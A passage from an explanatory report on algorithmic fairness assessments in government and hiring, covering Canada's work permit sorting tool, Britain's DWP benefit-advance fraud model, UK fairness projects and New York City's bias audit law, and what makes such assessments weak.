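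| Data | Women picked | Men picked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, open applications | 3,316 of 11,119 (29.8%) | 3,633 of 10,288 (35.3%) |
| 2022 season | 16,818 of 34,899 (48.2%) | 17,407 of 35,823 (48.6%) |
| 2019 season | 18,338 of 39,150 (46.8%) | 18,858 of 41,095 (45.9%) |

The 2023 gap is 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. IRCC suggests, plausibly, that more women may apply for work with children or older people, which requires extra criminal or medical checks. The earlier seasons are better evidence in the tool's favour, because the gap almost disappears in 2022 and slightly favours women in 2019. IRCC concluded that the tool had no significant disproportionate impact. It may be right, but it set no limit in advance, so a reader can't tell what size of gap would have changed its conclusion.

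The analysis also lacks the figures needed to calculate a true positive rate. Officers approved 81% of the slower group in 2019, so 34,653 people qualified for a permit but missed the fast route. IRCC doesn't say how many of them were women.

Differences between nationalities were much larger. The tool picked 52% of applicants from Chile and none of the roughly 3,100 from South Korea and Taiwan, who all need a medical examination first. IRCC attributes such differences to Canada's agreements with each country and its admission rules, "but not to the model itself". This explains why the tool treats the groups differently, but whether that amounts to indirect discrimination also depends on the reasons for the medical rule. The analysis doesn't discuss those reasons, though there may be good ones.

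Data scientists from the foreign ministry then reviewed the tool using IRCC's own documents. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, a four-page summary, reports that they had no significant concerns but recommended that IRCC name who would monitor the tool and explain how it would stop officers from relying on it too much. In response, IRCC revised its plan for quality checks. Staff now fully reassess a random sample of applications twice a week, and another team produces regular statistics. The summary doesn't mention the gap between women and men. The tool's design was already settled, and IRCC records no change to the sorting rules.

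Some systems get less attention. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a risk score of 30, which is Level I, to a machine-learning model that helps employment insurance officers decide which claims need work. At that level, the department did not need an equality analysis, peer review or public notice, even though the model, unlike the work permit tool, learned from data.

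### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent for staff to investigate. The model profiled around a million people in one year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

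It took years for the public to learn how the model treated different groups. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* reports that DWP turned down many freedom-of-information requests before the National Audit Office confirmed in July 2022 that DWP was using machine learning to detect fraud. At the end of 2024, Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an 11-page "fairness analysis" by DWP staff. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the staff found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* adds that DWP had assessed the model several times since at least July 2023, and that each time the model and staff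 checks together wrongly flagged some groups more often.

The two statements in the analysis may be consistent, because DWP has data on so many people that it can detect a trivial gap. The council's test had too few people to detect even an important one. Suppose a model screens 900,000 people from one group and 100,000 from another and flags about 3% of each. A gap of little more than a tenth of a percentage point would be statistically significant. To decide whether a gap matters, DWP would need to compare the gap's size with a limit and consider how a wrong flag affects someone waiting for money.

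DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) weighs the disparities against the scale of the fraud, the model's safeguards and the delays for claimants. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, and says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of the fraud. It also argues that it can't do nothing. That is a good reason to have some check against fraud, but it doesn't show whether another model or a simpler check could catch as much while wrongly flagging fewer people from the affected groups.

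DWP's official transparency record, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model*, contains a more definite commitment, to retrain the model if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities. Every known analysis has found some, so any retraining evidently did not remove them all. The record also describes a useful safeguard, in which DWP mixes high-risk requests with requests from a control group before sending them to staff, partly to reduce human bias. If the control group is random, it also lets DWP estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group. DWP withholds the model's name and version from the record.

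The released analysis clearly affected what DWP published. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, drew on the charity's evidence when it concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. It has since done so for this model, which it still uses.

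### What hindered four British projects

The Fairness Innovation Challenge shows how hard this work can be, even for specialists with funding. The British government set it up in 2023 with more than £465,000 for four projects, and the equality and data protection regulators advised them. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the results.

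| Team | System it examined | What it found | What it built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | Predictions that alert tutors to struggling students | Gender and disability bias that varied between modules | A dashboard for students and a framework for universities |
| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, which rates the mood of financial texts | No significant gap between the Global North and South, but ratings that were easy to manipulate | A tool for recording fairness information during development |
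| Coefficient Systems and Bays Consulting | Language models that rank CVs | Racial and gender bias that varied by job | An open-source testing kit |
| King's College London | A model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital | Worse results for patients with short records, and data that under-represented women | A redesigned model that uses clinical guidelines |

Teams often had trouble getting data on protected characteristics, and two used artificial data instead. The CV team had a language model write eight nearly identical CVs for each of four jobs, changed only the names, and had each model under test rank them 200 times per job. One model favoured women for a human resources post and men for a software engineering post. Averaging the results for both jobs could make that model look fair, so an employer needs the result for the job it is filling.

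Choosing a measure also took considerable work. The Open University team studied existing gaps in students' results and the types of error in its predictions before choosing equal true positive rates and equal selection rates. The CV team had a further problem because many commercial recruitment tools are too opaque for outsiders to examine.

The King's College team made the most substantial design change. Its new model worked about equally well for patients with long and short records, and clinicians agreed with it in roughly 90% of test cases. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the bias against women, because the original data reflected hospitals' failure to recognise cardiac arrest in women, and clinicians might make the same mistake. The published findings don't compare error rates for women and men before and after the redesign.

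### How developers record fairness requirements

Official programmes attract teams that already care about fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) describes more ordinary practice. It reports interviews with 26 people who build or manage AI systems, with projects in 23 countries. The interviewers asked how each person's team documented its fairness requirements, and some people gave more than one answer.

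| How the team records them | People |
|---|---|
| On shared platforms such as Jira, Confluence or Google Drive | 11 |
| No official documentation | 10 |
| In dedicated documents, such as an ethics approval | 4 |
| In logs or company databases | 3 |

One person who had no documentation said that everything went through internal meetings. If a requirement is only discussed in meetings, a new colleague cannot find it and a tester cannot check it.

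Where requirements existed, they were often loose. Only three people described turning fairness concerns into formal, measurable requirements, and only one used fairness metrics to decide what the requirements should be. Another considered a model for Covid-19 data fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%. One fairness requirement was that a model should predict traffic equally well on all types of road, which has no obvious connection to discrimination. By contrast, a data science manager's team broke down its results by gender, age and region in model cards and discussed fairness when planning each stage of work.

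These interviews can't show how common missing documentation is. Even a random sample of 26 would only narrow the true share to between about 20% and 60%, and this sample wasn't random. Many participants worked on telecommunications or computer vision, where teams may have less reason to write equality goals than teams that screen benefit applications. But participants in several countries and at different levels of seniority reported the problem, and participants often said that deadlines and missing features took priority over fairness.

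### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, along with impact ratios, which divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish very low ratios and keep using the tool.

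For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 of these employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight, and then publish nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a violation, which is why Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance". Their finding mostly shows that a duty achieves little when the organisation decides for itself whether the duty applies.

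In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the responsible agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

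#### What the audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which produced 44 reports covering 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because their reports contained about 30 ratios each, and an audit counts toward the 53% if it has even one low ratio. Some low ratios probably came from very small groups, so they don't establish discrimination.

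Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and sometimes this was true of most of them. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

> lowest rate = selected / (applied + unknown)
>
> highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applied + unknown)

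Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 known Black applicants, and the highest selection rate for any group is 50%. The published ratio is then 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown race were all Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% (40/150) to 60% (90/150), and the ratio from 0.53 to 1.2. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8, but the assumption about the unknown applicants is deliberately extreme. If they had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure would be 28%.

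Some audits gave almost no information about the tool in use. The law allows invented test data when real data is too scarce, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores could differ between groups only by chance. The law also lets employers pool their data, so a company can publish an audit based largely or entirely on other companies' applicants. That company may set a different passing score, which could change the result. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

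### Evidence that assessments change systems

Several assessments or tests have led to changes. Canada's immigration department improved its monitoring after a peer review, King's College redesigned a model after finding it worked badly for some patients, and Amsterdam dropped Smart Check. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers avoided automated tools because of the law. Avoiding the tools might protect applicants, or it might return them to recruiters whose decisions nobody audits.

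Examples like these can't show how often assessments make a difference. An organisation might have made the same change anyway, and assessments that achieved nothing attract less attention. The strongest examples also come from measuring results rather than completing a form.

There is even less evidence on discrimination itself. The best figure is from the American hospital model. Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and a new target cut that excess by 84%. But outside researchers prompted the change after the model had been in use for years, and the figure comes from a recalculation on past data. Raman and colleagues also cite well-publicised audits that led companies to change models already in use. Both examples support publicised outside testing, but they provide much less evidence about a document that an organisation writes about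 its own system before launch.

None of these studies compares similar systems with and without a written assessment and then measures how people fared. Canada's scoring system could make such a comparison possible. A system that scores 25% is Level I and one that scores 26% is Level II, so systems just above and below the line should be similar except for the extra requirements. Researchers could compare the gaps between groups a year after launch. They would need many more systems than Canada has published, and would have to check whether departments adjust their answers to stay below the line.

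### Signs of a weak document

Until someone does that research, a reader can at least look for features that make it hard for an assessment to affect a decision.

- *The organisation wrote it after buying or launching the system.* DWP was using machine learning by July 2022, and the earliest fairness analysis known to the public dates from a year later. By then the easiest changes are to staff training and monitoring. A reader should compare the date of the first version, if it is available, with the date of the contract.
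- *It names no groups.* "All users" or "vulnerable people" gives a tester nothing to compare. New York's law names sex and race, and almost all of its audits cover those and nothing else, so a tool that rejects disabled applicants could get a perfect result.
- *It sets no limit.* IRCC called two profiles "very similar" and DWP reported "no immediate concerns", but neither phrase tells a reader what result would have been unacceptable.
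- *Its only safeguard is that a human decides.* In an assessment of rule-based sorting tools, IRCC (2023) relies on officers to make every final decision and trains them not to let the sorting influence them. It also checks their decisions afterwards, which is the part that could reveal whether the training works. Many documents stop at the first sentence.
- *It records no changed decision.* A team that examined a complex system and altered nothing was either very lucky or not looking hard. The summary of IRCC's peer review is better in this respect, because it sets out each recommendation next to the department's response.

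These signs are easy to fake. A team could name ten groups, choose a limit it knows the system will meet, and record a trivial change as a result of the assessment. A short document can also be good. All five signs are meant to show whether a bad result could have stopped or altered the system, and readers can sometimes find that out only by talking to the people involved.

### Paperwork, or evidence for others

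Critics call these assessments paperwork, and they have a strong case. Employers in New York can satisfy the law with random numbers. DWP has repeatedly found disparities and still uses its model. Amsterdam collected approvals for a system it later abandoned. Assessments also take up staff time that could go into testing, and a completed form may reassure managers who would otherwise have asked questions.

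The usual reply is that a written record helps people outside the organisation even when it changes no one's mind inside it. Without DWP's analysis, the charity would have had little to show the parliamentary committee. Anyone can use IRCC's table to calculate a gap that the department didn't report, and researchers were able to use the New York audits to show how poor many of those audits were. In Bridges, the police lost partly because they had no evidence that they had looked for bias. This seems to be the best-supported benefit of written assessments, though it depends on journalists, charities or claimants having the time and skill to use them.

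It also depends on organisations writing candid documents and making them available, which they have reasons to avoid. A frank account of a known gap could help someone sue. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged" review of their existing audits with outside lawyers, which would generally let them keep the findings from a court. This is normal legal advice and may well lead some employers to fix their tools, but the public would learn only what the employer chose to publish. According to Big Brother Watch, DWP also went to court to try to keep details of its model's data risks secret.

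Publication rules can deal with part of this. Employers in New York often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the regulator, and that the regulator keep them all, including older versions, on one public page. They also want each tool to have a version number, so that a reader who sees a better result one year can tell whether the employer changed the tool or only the data.
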